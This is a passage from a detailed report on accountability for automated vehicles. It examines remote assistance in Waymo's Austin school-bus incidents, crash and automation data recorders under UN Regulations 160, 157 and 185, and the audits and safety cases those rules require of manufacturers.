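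"Most" is weaker evidence than it sounds because the investigation covered far more time after the fix than before it. The total number of incidents is also not public, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate. Still, the fix clearly did not end the problem. Besides better detection of buses, the car in Austin would have needed a rule to stay stopped while its own sensors still detected an extended stop arm, because otherwise it could still defer to a mistaken human.

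### The records that tracing would need

To judge who was responsible for the car's decision in Austin, an investigator would need a record of the whole exchange.

| Record | What an investigator could learn from it | What the NTSB has published |
|---|---|---|
| The question | What an answer could mean | The full wording |
| The image or video shown | Whether a careful person could have answered correctly | Nothing |
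| The answer | What the assistant told the car | "No" |
| The delay at each stage | Whether the picture was out of date or the assistant rushed | The order of events, without times |
| The assistant's identity | Their training, certificates and workload that morning | The city where they worked |
| The software's own assessment, before and after | Whether the answer changed what the car did | That the car moved off afterwards |

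Investigators, unlike the public, need the assistant's name because they may want to ask what the assistant saw and understood. The image is the most important missing item. If it clearly showed a yellow bus with its stop arms out, the assistant made a bad mistake. If a passing car blocked the view, much of the fault lies with whoever designed a system that accepted a plain "No" and perhaps offered no way to say "I can't tell".

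Waymo probably has most of the records that tracing needs. McNamara writes that the company logs every interaction and audits the logs regularly. Tesla and Zoox also told Markey that they log what their remote staff do. Aurora said it records each session from the moment a specialist opens the software and links the recording to that person's user ID. A log of someone's actions may not preserve what was on their screen, so Aurora's description comes closest to what tracing needs. None of the four companies told Markey how long it keeps these records.

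Outsiders may never learn that a remote assistant made a mistake. NHTSA's Standing General Order covers only crashes, and the Waymo car in Austin hit nobody. The Austin cases became known because the school district reported them, and its buses carry cameras that film drivers who ignore the stop arms. Outside cameras would capture few other mistakes by remote assistants.

### Whether the assistant is the person in control

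The best argument for the assistants is that they bring human judgement to situations the software handles badly, and can recognise reasons that nobody programmed the car to consider. When a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, an assistant called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. By contrast, the Cruise car pulled over by itself with a woman underneath it.

But Waymo's assistants can get involved only when a car requests help, so they cannot correct a mistake the software makes with high confidence. They spend a few seconds on each car before moving to another, and Waymo measures their performance partly by how quickly they handle requests. They are better prepared than someone who pushes a button whenever a light comes on, because they train for each type of request and recertify every six months. Even so, they only answer the question in the request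 and have little control over what happens as a result.

If the Austin assistant's answer set the car moving, the assistant had considerable authority in practice. Under Flemisch and colleagues' rule, responsibility for the outcome also requires the ability to answer correctly, which depends on the missing image. Waymo withdraws an assistant's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining. This is a sensible precaution, but if the company did nothing else, it would create what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, in which a remote worker takes the blame for a badly worded question.

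The people who design and run the service have a stronger claim to be in control. They decide which situations trigger a request, how to word it, and whether one person's "No" is enough to send a car past a bus. They also decide how many assistants are on duty and how to train them. Their decisions apply to the whole fleet, and they have time to think about them. Waymo's own position supports this view, because if remote staff only advise and the automated system makes every driving decision, responsibility for those decisions traces back to whoever built and approved the system.

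The tracing condition requires an actual person, so "the designers" is still too vague to satisfy it. The members of Waymo's Safety Board are possible candidates. According to the company's recall filing, the board reviewed information about the school-bus problem on 2 December 2025, including how often human drivers pass buses illegally, and decided on the recall. Its members had the findings and the authority to act, which is more than the NTSB could establish about anyone at Uber. The filing does not show whether any of them knew that, even after the fix, a wrong answer from a remote assistant could send a car past a bus. Minutes of that meeting, and of any meeting after 12 January, would be better evidence of tracing than anything in the car.

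An outside audit is a weaker substitute. According to McNamara, the certification company TÜV SÜD spent several days at a Waymo assistance centre in 2025 and confirmed that the programme followed an industry best practice. Auditors can check how a company trains its assistants and whether they advise the cars without driving them, but they can't guarantee that each answer is correct, and the Austin incident happened after the audit.

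### What the UN rules leave undefined

The UN's 2026 regulation on automated driving, No. 185, refers to remote functions repeatedly but defines only remote termination. WMG, a research group at the University of Warwick, found this in the April draft, where it counted 19 such references (GlobalAutoRegs (2026)). The UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted a lightly amended version of that draft in June. Governments can still object to it until at least late January 2027, under the procedure described by the United Nations (2026).

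The working group had tried to agree on more but failed. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal to explain that "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" mean the same thing in the regulation. Both terms would cover cases in which the automated system needs support for tactical functions while it continues to perform the entire dynamic driving task. This is awkward because tactical decisions are part of that task. In Austin, a person appears to have made one such decision, whether to pass a stopped bus.

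According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK's list of corrections to the new rules notes that they do not provide for recording remote termination. An investigator might therefore be unable to tell from the required records that someone had shut down the automation remotely.

Remote assistance has been on the group's list of future work since May. The UK proposes to agree on the four categories first, then add definitions in a supplement that creates no new duties. Requirements might come later, including what a car must do when the remote help it expects does not arrive. National law can go further in the meantime. German law, for example, gives a "technical supervisor" specific duties. Definitions alone would help an authority decide whether the person in Novi was assisting or driving, but they would not require companies to keep the picture that person saw.

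## What vehicle recorders must store and what cars now carry

Most of the evidence about the software in the Tempe, Key Largo and San Francisco crashes came from logs that Uber, Tesla and Cruise had designed for their own engineers. Recorder rules are supposed to guarantee a minimum record, whatever a company chooses to keep. The oldest rules cover event data recorders (EDRs), which developed from airbag electronics. The newest, UN Regulation No. 185, requires pictures of the scene but is not yet in force.

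In the framework document quoted by Doherty (2021), UN negotiators originally wanted a single function to provide data that could establish "the cause of any crash" as well as the status of the automated system and the driver. The working group then divided the job between EDRs, which would record the physical crash in conventional vehicles, and a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), which would first appear in cars with Level 3 lane keeping. Neither device recorded what an automated car had detected, so for several years the rules covered the status of the system and driver much better than the cause of a crash.

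### The rules side by side

UN Regulation No. 160 covers event data recorders (EDRs) in cars and vans, and its American counterpart is Part 563 of the federal vehicle rules. UN Regulation No. 157, the first international rule for a Level 3 system, introduced the Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD). In the EU, Regulation 2022/1426 sets separate recording requirements for fully automated vehicles. UN Regulation No. 185 and the parallel Global Technical Regulation No. 26 cover automated driving systems in general.

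| Rule | What starts a record | What it stores | Length of each record | How long it stays | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 160 | Speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds, an airbag fires, or a pedestrian-protection device such as a pop-up bonnet activates | Speed, pedals, steering, seat belts, crash forces | 5 seconds before impact and a fraction of a second after | Until a later event overwrites it; locked after an airbag fires | National law decides; in the EU, authorities, for accident research |
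| US Part 563 | Speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds, or an airbag fires | Speed, pedals, seat belts, crash forces | 5 seconds before impact, or 20 under a 2024 amendment | As above | Mainly people with the owner's consent or a court order, using a tool that is on sale |
| UN Regulation 157 | A listed event, such as activation, a takeover request or an emergency manoeuvre | Type of event, reason, date, time, software version | A single moment | Until newer entries replace it; suggested capacity of 2,500 entries, or about six months | National law decides; the data must be readable through a standard interface |
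| EU 2022/1426 | A similar list, plus requests to a remote operator and the operator's inputs | Much the same | A single moment | Until newer entries replace it | EU and national law decide |
| UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 | A listed event, or a trigger such as a collision | Event entries; around a trigger, also vehicle movement, detected objects and images | A single moment for events; for images, 7 seconds either side of the trigger | Several months for data around a trigger, judging by manufacturers' comments | National law decides; the interface must follow a public standard |

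China's mandatory standard, GB 44497-2024, took effect in January 2026. Like Regulation 185, it distinguishes between recording single moments and recording longer periods. A risk of collision, as well as an actual collision, triggers the recording of a period.

The EU entry on remote operators is important for cases like the one in Austin because a time-stamped request and reply would at least show that a person had been involved, though it would not preserve the picture the operator saw. Regulation 157 does not require such an entry because the cars it covers have a driver.

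### Crash recorders and the length of the record

An EDR continuously overwrites its readings until something triggers it to save them. It keeps two readings a second for five seconds, or about ten values each for speed, accelerator and brake. These are enough to show whether a driver braked before hitting a wall, but not much else.

The American amendment of December 2024 raises this to ten readings a second for 20 seconds, or about 200 values. NHTSA issued it with compliance due to start in September 2027. In Key Largo, George McGee had a clear view of the junction for about 11 seconds. At his speed, a five-second record would cover the last 140 metres and a 20-second record about 550 metres, including the whole time he could have seen the stop sign. Neither would show that Autopilot was on, because Part 563 has no entry for it.

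The UN group is making a similar change. According to GlobalAutoRegs, in March 2026 it chose ten readings a second instead of two for the next revision of the EDR rules, despite manufacturers' complaints about the burden. Regulators argued that investigators need the finer data to reconstruct a crash. They had the better case, since emergency braking can begin and end between two readings half a second apart. The group has scheduled that revision for March 2027 and another for November 2028.

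According to the text on EUR-Lex, Regulation 160 also excludes the vehicle identification number, location, information about the driver, and the date and time of the event. Investigators would find these data useful. Excluding them protects privacy, but someone then has to match the file to the right crash by other means. The regulation also does not require a car to record a listed item if the car has no sensor that can provide it in the required format, and the manufacturer need not add one.

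### What Regulation 185 adds

The UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted Regulation 185 at its 22–26 June 2026 session. The United Nations notified governments on 30 July, which started a six-month period for objections. The regulation fails if more than one-fifth of the countries in the 1958 vehicle agreement object. Otherwise it takes effect in late January 2027 at the earliest, though a country can decline to apply it. The regulation covers passenger and goods vehicles of all sizes and some light four-wheelers.

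Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a different treaty, the 1998 agreement, to which the United States is a party. The regulation does not bind American manufacturers by itself. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to begin adopting all or part of such a regulation into its own law, and that a country that finds it cannot do so gives written notice and a reason.

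Both texts require two kinds of record. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* describes the first as time-stamped events, such as switching a feature on or off, leaving the operational design domain or starting a fallback response. The second is *time-series data*, meaning repeated measurements over a period around a trigger such as a collision. These include the vehicle's movement and sensor data. For example, a time-stamped event might show that the car started an emergency stop at 08:14:32, while a time series would show how its speed fell and where nearby objects were during the stop.

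Until the spring of 2026, the draft left blank whether images were compulsory. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the correction, which makes them mandatory from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it.

The European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom proposed wording on "detected objects" in February 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026). The UN group approved definitions that month. Object data are most useful alongside images, because investigators can then compare what was in the road with what the software detected. If an image shows a person who is missing from the object data, the car's perception failed; if the person is in both, investigators still have to find out why the car did not respond. The NTSB needed Uber's help to distinguish between these failures in Tempe.

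Seven seconds is a reasonable recording length for the crashes described earlier. Uber's system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, which a seven-second record would include but a five-second one would miss. The Cruise car began to drag the pedestrian 1.8 seconds after hitting her and came to rest at 8.8 seconds. Images up to 7 seconds would have shown that the car moved again, but not where it stopped. How much of the woman they showed would depend on the camera, since Cruise's side camera recorded her legs but a forward camera might have shown an empty road.

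Some newer driving software converts camera images into steering and braking without producing an explicit list of objects. An investigator may then have the images and the car's movements but little record of the processing between them, which would make it much harder to tell a failure to detect someone from a decision not to brake. The Commission submitted a proposal on recording for these "End2End" systems in March 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*.

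### One pedestrian collision, three recorders

Suppose a Level 3 car is driving at 20 km/h in a motorway traffic jam. Its driver is reading, as Level 3 allows. A woman gets out of a stopped van and walks between the lanes, where the car's front camera has a view of her for five seconds. The software detects her but predicts that she will stay beside the van. It starts emergency braking 0.4 seconds before impact. The driver looks up and grabs the wheel 0.2 seconds before impact, which switches the automation off. The car hits her at about 12 km/h and breaks her leg.

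The EDR probably stores nothing. If the car weighs 1,800 kg and the woman 75 kg, and they briefly move together after the impact, the collision reduces the car's speed by

12 × 75 / (1,800 + 75) ≈ 0.5 km/h.

Hard braking at 0.9 g takes off another 4.8 km/h in 0.15 seconds, so the total is about 5.3 km/h, still below the threshold of 8, and no airbag fires. A pop-up bonnet would trigger a recorder under Regulation 160, but few cars have one and it would not normally activate at this speed. The car's weight is the main reason the threshold is not reached. Without braking, the car would have to hit the woman at about 200 km/h to cross it. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025), a project for the UK Department for Transport, likewise warns that collisions with pedestrians and cyclists may not trigger an EDR.

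A DSSAD under Regulation 157 does better because it records the automation being switched on, the start of the emergency manoeuvre, the driver's override and the collision, if the car detected it. Timestamps are accurate only to about a second, but the data must preserve the order of entries that share one. An investigator could therefore tell that the driver took the wheel before the impact, but not that it was 0.2 seconds before.

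This record is accurate but could still mislead. Its last entry before the collision shows the driver in charge, as a similar log would have in Tempe and Key Largo. Anyone who used only that entry to decide who was driving would blame a person who had no time to act, and so help make the driver one of Elish's moral crumple zones.

A recorder under Regulation 185 would have the same kinds of entries, along with the time series.

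| Question | EDR | DSSAD under Regulation 157 | Recorder under Regulation 185 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the automation on? | No record | Yes, until the driver's override | Yes, until the driver's override |
| How long did the driver have to act? | No record | About a second or less | A finer estimate, from the vehicle's movement and the images |
| Was the woman visible? | No record | Cannot show | Yes, for five seconds |
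| Had the software detected her? | No record | Cannot show | Yes |
| Why did the car brake so late? | No record | Cannot show | Rules out a failure to detect her, but does not show the rule the software followed |
| Who approved that rule? | No record | Cannot show | Cannot show |

The car was about 28 metres away when the woman came into view, and it could have stopped within a few metres. With the third recorder, an investigator could establish that the car had room to stop and had detected someone it needed to stop for. This would be good evidence about the tracking condition, but a single crash would not show how the car responds to other people beside stopped vans. To learn that, the investigator would need the software's prediction rules or tests of similar situations.

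None of the recorders can show whether the tracing condition was met, because the evidence of what the engineers knew is in the manufacturer's files. But an investigator could use the third recording to identify which decision to ask about, the decision to assume that people near stopped vehicles will stay where they are.

### Whether a near-collision should start a recording

If the woman had jumped back in time, the time series might never have been saved, even though the software would have had the same weakness. It is best to find such a weakness before anyone is hurt. The UK raised the issue of near misses in the UN group in January 2025, and the Commission later proposed *time to collision* as a trigger. Time to collision is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 10 metres from a stationary object and approaching it at 10 metres a second has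 a time to collision of one second.

The trade associations for carmakers (OICA) and European suppliers (CLEPA) submitted a position paper on the proposed trigger on 31 October 2025. Five days later, the Commission submitted a proposal to define and apply the trigger. By early December, the Commission had submitted two more versions of its proposal, and SAE International had suggested thresholds.

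The two associations' clearest published objection is to a related trigger in lorries and buses, sudden deceleration. In a May 2026 paper summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), they argued that it is an unreliable sign of a crash and too sensitive a trigger for data that a vehicle must store for several months. They preferred to rely on a detected collision, with airbag deployment or a new independent trigger alongside it.

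The same difficulty applies to time to collision. Two oncoming cars, each travelling at 80 km/h on an ordinary two-lane road, have a time to collision of one second when they are 44 metres apart, yet they pass safely. A simple trigger set at one second would save a recording for every oncoming car. With 300 oncoming cars an hour and 14 seconds of images for each, an hour's driving would produce 70 minutes of recordings. The useful recordings would soon be overwritten, or the manufacturer would have to pay for a lot of storage.

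One of the Commission's December papers covers both a "Euclidean" and a "predicted" version of the trigger. A predicted version could ignore the oncoming cars by calculating that their paths will not cross. But that calculation could contain the mistake investigators are looking for. A trigger based on Uber's predictions of Herzberg's path would have responded late. In the motorway example, a predicted trigger would have ignored the woman beside the van.

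These are good reasons to avoid a crude trigger, but not to give up on recording near-collisions. Emergency braking and sharp swerves by the automated system are much rarer than oncoming cars, and the car already detects when it has started one. Chen and Hynd include near misses and emergency manoeuvres among the events a DSSAD should help regulators understand. A combined trigger would miss some cases in which the software failed to detect the danger, but it would collect many more examples than waiting for injuries.

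The objectors have won for now. At its March 2026 meeting, the group decided it still had to clarify what counts as a near miss and what recording one would add to safety. It deferred the subject to a second phase, with proposed amendments due by the end of October 2027 and final ones a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Even if that phase adds a near-collision trigger, the Austin school bus incident would probably not have set it off, because the Waymo car did not come close to hitting anyone.

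### Who may read the data

In the United States, federal law treats crash recorder data as the property of the vehicle's owner or lessee, with exceptions for courts, safety investigations and a few other uses. The EU instead gives access to national authorities for accident research and analysis. The EU rule protects drivers better from insurers and employers, but victims in the position of Benavides Leon's family depend on an authority to share its findings.

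The UN group's guidance for Regulation 185 calls for an electronic interface that follows a public standard, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The owner should also be able to see on the vehicle's display when the automation was switched on and off, although data-protection law may limit access to the exact times. A standard interface would reduce the need for someone like greentheonly to work out the format of a manufacturer's files, but it would not settle who has the right to connect to it.

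The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most carmakers selling in the United States, criticised the draft global regulation for giving "authorized entities" access to data without defining them or specifying what legal process they would need. The Alliance also objected that some data, including location, would be available through the infotainment screen, where another user of the car might see it. The later guidance mentions only activation and deactivation data in connection with the display, which may resolve part of the second objection. The first is harder to resolve internationally because countries disagree about when police need a warrant.

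Location and timestamps can show where someone sleeps or works. The images also show people who never agreed to be recorded, including every pedestrian in view. Limiting the images to 14 seconds around a trigger is a sensible compromise, but a trigger that saves a recording every few seconds would defeat that limit, which is another reason not to use one.

The Alliance also worried about litigation. It warned that safety cases, internal records, incident reports and DSSAD data would together give plaintiffs a large body of evidence, and it asked that internal safety analyses be protected from use as admissions in court. The concern has some merit, because engineers may stop writing down their doubts if they expect a jury to hear them. But tracing depends on this kind of evidence. A broad protection would leave mainly the recorder's data from the last few seconds before a crash, which usually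 show the driver's actions more clearly than anyone else's. Despite its objections, the Alliance urged the United States to vote for the regulation.

### Whether the data will survive

A recorder can lose evidence even if no one tampers with it. Regulation 157 requires the recorder's data to remain retrievable after an impact as severe as those in standard crash tests, even if the car has lost its main power supply. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026), the UN group agreed in February on wording for power and communication failures but not on whether storage must resist fire.

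Storing the data outside the vehicle would protect them from a fire, and the guidance for Regulation 185 allows manufacturers to do this if the data remain readily available and retrievable. But a severe crash can break the antenna before the upload finishes, and a company can lose track of a file it received, as Tesla did after the Key Largo crash. A rule requiring the car to keep its own copy for a fixed period, even after the server confirmed the upload, would have made that mistake much less important.

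Protections against deliberate alteration of recorded data mostly address outsiders. Regulation 157 requires a design that resists manipulation, and Chen and Hynd list protection against tampering among the standards that new recorders must meet. Encryption and access controls can stop an owner from erasing evidence of a takeover request. They are less effective against the manufacturer, which writes the software, holds the keys and decides what counts as a detected object. Stored images at least let investigators check the manufacturer's interpretation.

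### What cars on the road carry

Nearly all new cars have crash recorders. The EU has required one in every new car since July 2024. The United States has never required them, and Part 563 applies only if a manufacturer chooses to fit one, but NHTSA has estimated that more than 99% of new light vehicles have a recorder that complies. So almost any recent car can supply a few seconds of speed and braking data after a severe crash.

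The DSSAD is much less common. EU law relies on Regulation 157 for automated vehicles that still have a driver, according to a recital published on EUR-Lex. Any model approved under that regulation must therefore have a DSSAD. The German authority granted the first such approval in December 2021, for Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot in the S-Class. BMW later received one for a Level 3 system in the 7 Series. Both systems were expensive options for motorway driving, and Mercedes-Benz left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class in early 2026. An approval therefore does not mean that many cars have the recorder.

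No vehicle yet carries a recorder approved under Regulation 185, because authorities can't grant approval before the regulation takes effect. Some vehicles may already have hardware that would qualify. Robotaxis tend to record far more than any of these rules require, as Uber's timeline and Cruise's 45-second video show. Their companies need the data to improve the software.

The United States has voluntary standards for such recordings, which companies can adopt, adapt or ignore. SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) adds a set of automation data to the usual EDR items, on the grounds that a crash with no human driver may have no witness apart from the system. SAE International's *Best Practice for Data Collection for Automated Driving System Dedicated Vehicles* recommends recording 39 items about what the system "saw" and "did".

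California goes further than federal law. Before a company can deploy automated cars to the public there, state law requires a separate mechanism that stores sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision in a form nobody can alter. The company must keep the data for three years. The 30-second minimum is more than four times the pre-crash period for images in Regulation 185, but it covers only the time before the collision. Cruise's worst failure in San Francisco, the dragging, came after the collision, so a recorder that met this minimum and stopped at the impact would not have recorded it.

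The data usually exist for driverless taxis, but getting companies to disclose them fully and honestly is difficult. Regulation 185 would help in countries that adopt it by setting a minimum for what vehicles must record and a public interface for retrieving it. It would help less with a company like Cruise, which had all the data the regulation requires but still omitted the dragging of a pedestrian from its written reports.

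### What Level 2 cars need not record

The regulation excludes Level 2 cars, which account for most of the automated driving that people now do. Under UN Regulation 171 the driver of such a car stays responsible throughout, so there is no handover for a DSSAD to record. This reasoning is legally sound, but investigators still need to know whether the driver or the system was steering, even when the driver was supposed to be supervising.

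The newer version of Regulation 160 does list the status of some assistance functions, such as adaptive cruise control, but only in the short record of a crash that triggers the EDR. If the motorway collision involved a Level 2 car, there may be no compulsory record. The manufacturer might have images, steering data and a history of the warnings the driver ignored, or it might have nothing, and the injured woman would have to rely on the manufacturer to search its own servers.

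Several groups want to change this. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety organisation, submitted a paper on recorders for driver assistance in September 2025, and a proposal for a dedicated storage system followed in December. The UN group is also discussing adding data from driver-assistance, drowsiness-warning and distraction-warning systems in the EDR revision due in March 2027. These data would be valuable because a record of a distraction warning could show whether the car had detected that the driver was not supervising it.

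These additions would still go into a crash recorder that a pedestrian is usually too light to trigger, and they would not cover the months before a crash. An EDR has no field for McGee's 23 strikeouts, which were the best evidence that his supervision had failed long before he reached Card Sound Road.

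## Auditing manufacturers under the 2026 UN rules

Tesla's system had recorded George McGee's inattention for three months before his crash. Evidence like this is useful long before anyone is hurt, if someone outside the company can ask to see it. For automated driving systems, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 set up audits, reviews and reports that can extend to a manufacturer's own files. These rules do not cover Level 2 cars like McGee's.

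Before a crash, an auditor can use recordings to check whether a company looks for problems. Uber had cabin footage of its safety drivers but seldom reviewed it. An auditor who asked in early 2018 how often anyone watched the footage would have found a serious weakness without having to understand the software. After a crash, the auditor can compare the recording with what the company predicted the car would do.

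### From the audit to the correction

In March 2026 the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the UN's vehicle-rules forum that the rules rely more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass-or-fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. The table combines outlines from UN News (2026) and GlobalAutoRegs with the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's comments on the draft.

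| Step | What the manufacturer does | What the authority can do |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Manages risk over the system's whole life | Audit the company's procedures |
| Testing | Tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads | Assess whether the tests are credible |
| Safety case | Argues, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk | Review the argument and run its own tests |
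| In-service monitoring and reporting | Watches the system on the road and reports specified events | Assess how the system performs after approval |
| Correction | Analyses the events and decides what to change | Audit how the company makes those decisions |

The first audit examines the company itself, covering who is accountable for safety, how staff identify risks and how safety requirements reach suppliers. Uber would probably have failed it in 2018, since its self-driving division had no safety department. This audit comes closer than any other official check to testing the tracing condition, because an auditor can ask who accepted a known risk and what that person understood about it.

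The safety case contains claims, arguments and supporting evidence. In it, the manufacturer must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

Under Regulation 185, the authority that approves the vehicle carries out the review, with help from the UN system's specialist inspection bodies. Other countries that apply the regulation generally accept the approval. In January 2026, Switzerland asked whether these countries would also have the powers that paragraph 17 of the draft gives to approval authorities. The United Kingdom replied that only the authority granting the approval would (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). So if a car approved in the Netherlands injures someone in Italy, Italian investigators might be able to read its recorder but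 would depend on the Dutch authority to use those powers.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, with no approval step. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that NHTSA has neither the legal authority nor the technical infrastructure to review safety cases before cars go on the road. The Alliance also complained that the draft global regulation did not specify how often audits would take place or what qualifications auditors would need.

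### Reports from the road

The draft global regulation has three tiers of reporting, according to Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation. Manufacturers must give timely notice of critical occurrences, send short-term reports on significant and critical ones, and report periodically on wider trends. Consumer Reports does not give a deadline in days for any tier. A fixed limit, like the five days in NHTSA's order, is easier to enforce than a duty to be "timely".

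The thresholds for these occurrences include an injury that needs medical attention and damage that requires a tow. The Alliance prefers the thresholds in NHTSA's order. It considers the injury threshold too broad because it could cover someone who goes to a pharmacy for a bandage. A broad threshold does include trivial cases, but minor injuries are much more common than serious ones, so they can reveal a pattern sooner.

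*In use monitoring of AVs*, a proposal for the United Kingdom from the transport research company TRL, adds a different trigger by requiring the manufacturer to immediately report any event indicating that the safety case was no longer valid. This is a good criterion because a near miss can disprove a claim about how the car behaves, while a serious crash may be entirely another driver's fault. Its weakness is that the manufacturer would usually be the first to judge whether an event had disproved a claim.

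After an event, the manufacturer analyses what happened and decides whether to change anything. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a May 2026 proposal for the official guidance under which manufacturers would analyse every occurrence but could close one without carrying out every corrective action they had identified. This is reasonable in principle, since a hurried software change can create new dangers. But a decision to leave a known weakness alone needs to be traceable to a person, so the file should record who closed the case, what they knew and why they thought the remaining risk was acceptable.

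### Following one claim about pedestrians

Suppose a manufacturer seeks approval for a driverless taxi that runs in one city at up to 40 km/h. Its safety case claims that the taxi yields to pedestrians who cross its path. (The figures in this example are invented.)

At 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs

11.1 × 0.5 + 11.1² / (2 × 6) ≈ 16 metres

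to stop. The manufacturer therefore argues that the taxi detects pedestrians from well beyond 16 metres, predicts when they may step into its path, and brakes early enough.

As evidence, the manufacturer runs thousands of simulated crossings and 300 track tests with a dummy, and the taxi yields in every track test. A taxi that failed in 1% of such crossings would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The track tests therefore can't confidently rule out a failure rate of nearly 1%. At that rate, a fleet that meets 10,000 crossing pedestrians a day could fail almost 100 times daily. Track tests also cover only the situations the testers anticipated, so the claim depends heavily on the simulations and, later, on data from the road.

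In the first month of service, the fleet fails to yield to pedestrians 12 times. Nobody is hurt, because the pedestrians jump back. Most of them had stepped out from beside a stopped van. The taxis detected them but predicted they would stay where they were, so the prediction part of the safety case's argument fails, though the detection part holds. The manufacturer has to correct the software, test it again and revise the safety case.

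An auditor can reach this conclusion only if the right records exist at every stage.

| Stage | Record | What an auditor cannot establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The streets, speeds and weather it covers | Whether a particular failure counts against it |
| Argument | The assumption about people beside vans, and who accepted it | Whose decision to examine |
| Simulation | The software version, the scenarios and the data that validated the simulator | Whether simulated pedestrians behaved like real ones |
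| Track tests | Every run, including failures | Whether the 300 successes were the only runs |
| Road | Failures to yield that injured nobody | Whether the claim holds in real traffic |
| Correction | The decision to change the software or leave it alone | Whether anyone acted on the warning |

*Traceability of safety claims* is the ability to follow a claim to its evidence and to follow new evidence back to the claims it affects. If the 12 near misses are in one database and the assumption about vans is in a document that nobody has linked to it, the company has all the information but may never notice that its argument has failed. In November 2025, Canada submitted a paper on verifying this kind of traceability to the UN group, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

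Driving on the road is the stage most likely to lack a record, because near misses do not yet trigger the recorder that Regulation 185 requires. A manufacturer may record near misses anyway, but an auditor then depends on what the company chose to save. The rules also nearly omitted clearer wording, proposed by the carmakers' association OICA, on how manufacturers must retain the data that validate their simulations. In May 2026, a month before the vote, experts noticed that the agreed text was missing from the draft and prepared revisions.

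### Why the rules avoid a fixed test

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the global regulation took about ten years to finalise and does not prescribe a single performance metric. One reason to avoid such a metric is that a test suited to a robotaxi may be irrelevant to an airport shuttle. Another is that a manufacturer can tune its software to a published test. AAMVA (2026), which represents the American officials who license drivers and register vehicles, supports the draft's preference for performance-based requirements.

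*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) finds that most methods for generating critical test situations ignore what a vehicle can physically do, so they reject vehicles unfairly for failing in situations they could not possibly handle. It also argues that a test's value depends on how the driving system chooses its manoeuvres and whether the results are reproducible. An automated driving system that copes with a hard case will not necessarily cope with easier ones, although engineers usually assume it will. A safety case at least requires the manufacturer to explain why a result in one situation should apply to others, which is also what the tracking condition is about.

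But without a fixed test, manufacturers face a standard that nobody knows how to measure. Consumer Reports and the Alliance disagree about most of the draft, yet both say that comparison with a "competent and careful human driver" needs objective criteria. Under proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers would explain how they apply the comparison, and no approach would be presumed better than another. Two companies could therefore compare their vehicles with very different hypothetical drivers.

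Audits are compatible with fixed tests, and a few such tests would make a useful minimum. In a Consumer Reports survey, 79% of American adults supported a "vision test" to check that automated vehicles detect people and objects as well as a human does. A company that passed the test would still have to defend the rest of its safety case. China has moved in this direction, telling the UN working party in January that its national regulation adds more detailed provisions to the draft.

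### Who chooses the evidence

The manufacturer designs the system, picks the tests, writes the argument and interprets the results. Consumer Reports warned that, without independent assessment, American safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". Regulation 185 reduces this risk because an authority reviews the safety case before approval. Still, the authority mostly sees evidence the manufacturer has selected, and a company may sincerely believe an argument that a hostile reader would refute. For example, outside researchers questioned Cruise's comparison with human drivers.

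The draft also calls for an independent review of the safety case, but according to the Alliance it does not specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company. The Alliance wants to allow internal reviewers who are organisationally separate from the engineers, partly because external ones would be scarce and would need access to trade secrets. Internal reviewers may well understand the system better, but they are not much protection if their careers depend on the company. Uber, Tesla and Cruise all had employees who could have raised the alarm.

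The Alliance also argues that no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft expects, and that review before deployment should therefore not be required. If countries do lack this capacity, there is also reason to doubt the approvals that their authorities grant.

Confirmatory tests are the best remedy because the authority, not the manufacturer, chooses what to test. An inspector could find the weakness in the pedestrian example in an afternoon by placing a dummy beside a parked van. The draft global regulation lets each country decide whether to use these tests. Their scope was contentious, and China, the United Kingdom and SAE International all submitted papers on it in late 2025. The Alliance suggests auditing the manufacturer's own testing instead, which would be cheaper, but the manufacturer would still choose which situations to test.

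The guidance document creates no new obligations, but it will partly determine how strictly auditors read the rules. The UN forum received it in November 2026 and plans to adopt it in March 2027. Some of the proposed edits would have weakened it. In July, one proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs deleted "evidence-based" from the description of safety assurance. Another replaced a sentence about ensuring "effective communication channels" with one about the existence of such channels. Cruise would have passed an audit that checked only whether channels existed, even though the paralegal writing its first report to NHTSA said he did not know about the dragging.

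### When one learned model does all the driving

The NTSB could explain much of the car's behaviour in Tempe by pointing to rules that Uber's engineers had written, such as the one-second braking delay. An *end-to-end* system may have no such rules, because a single AI model performs the whole driving task, from perceiving the road to deciding what to do.

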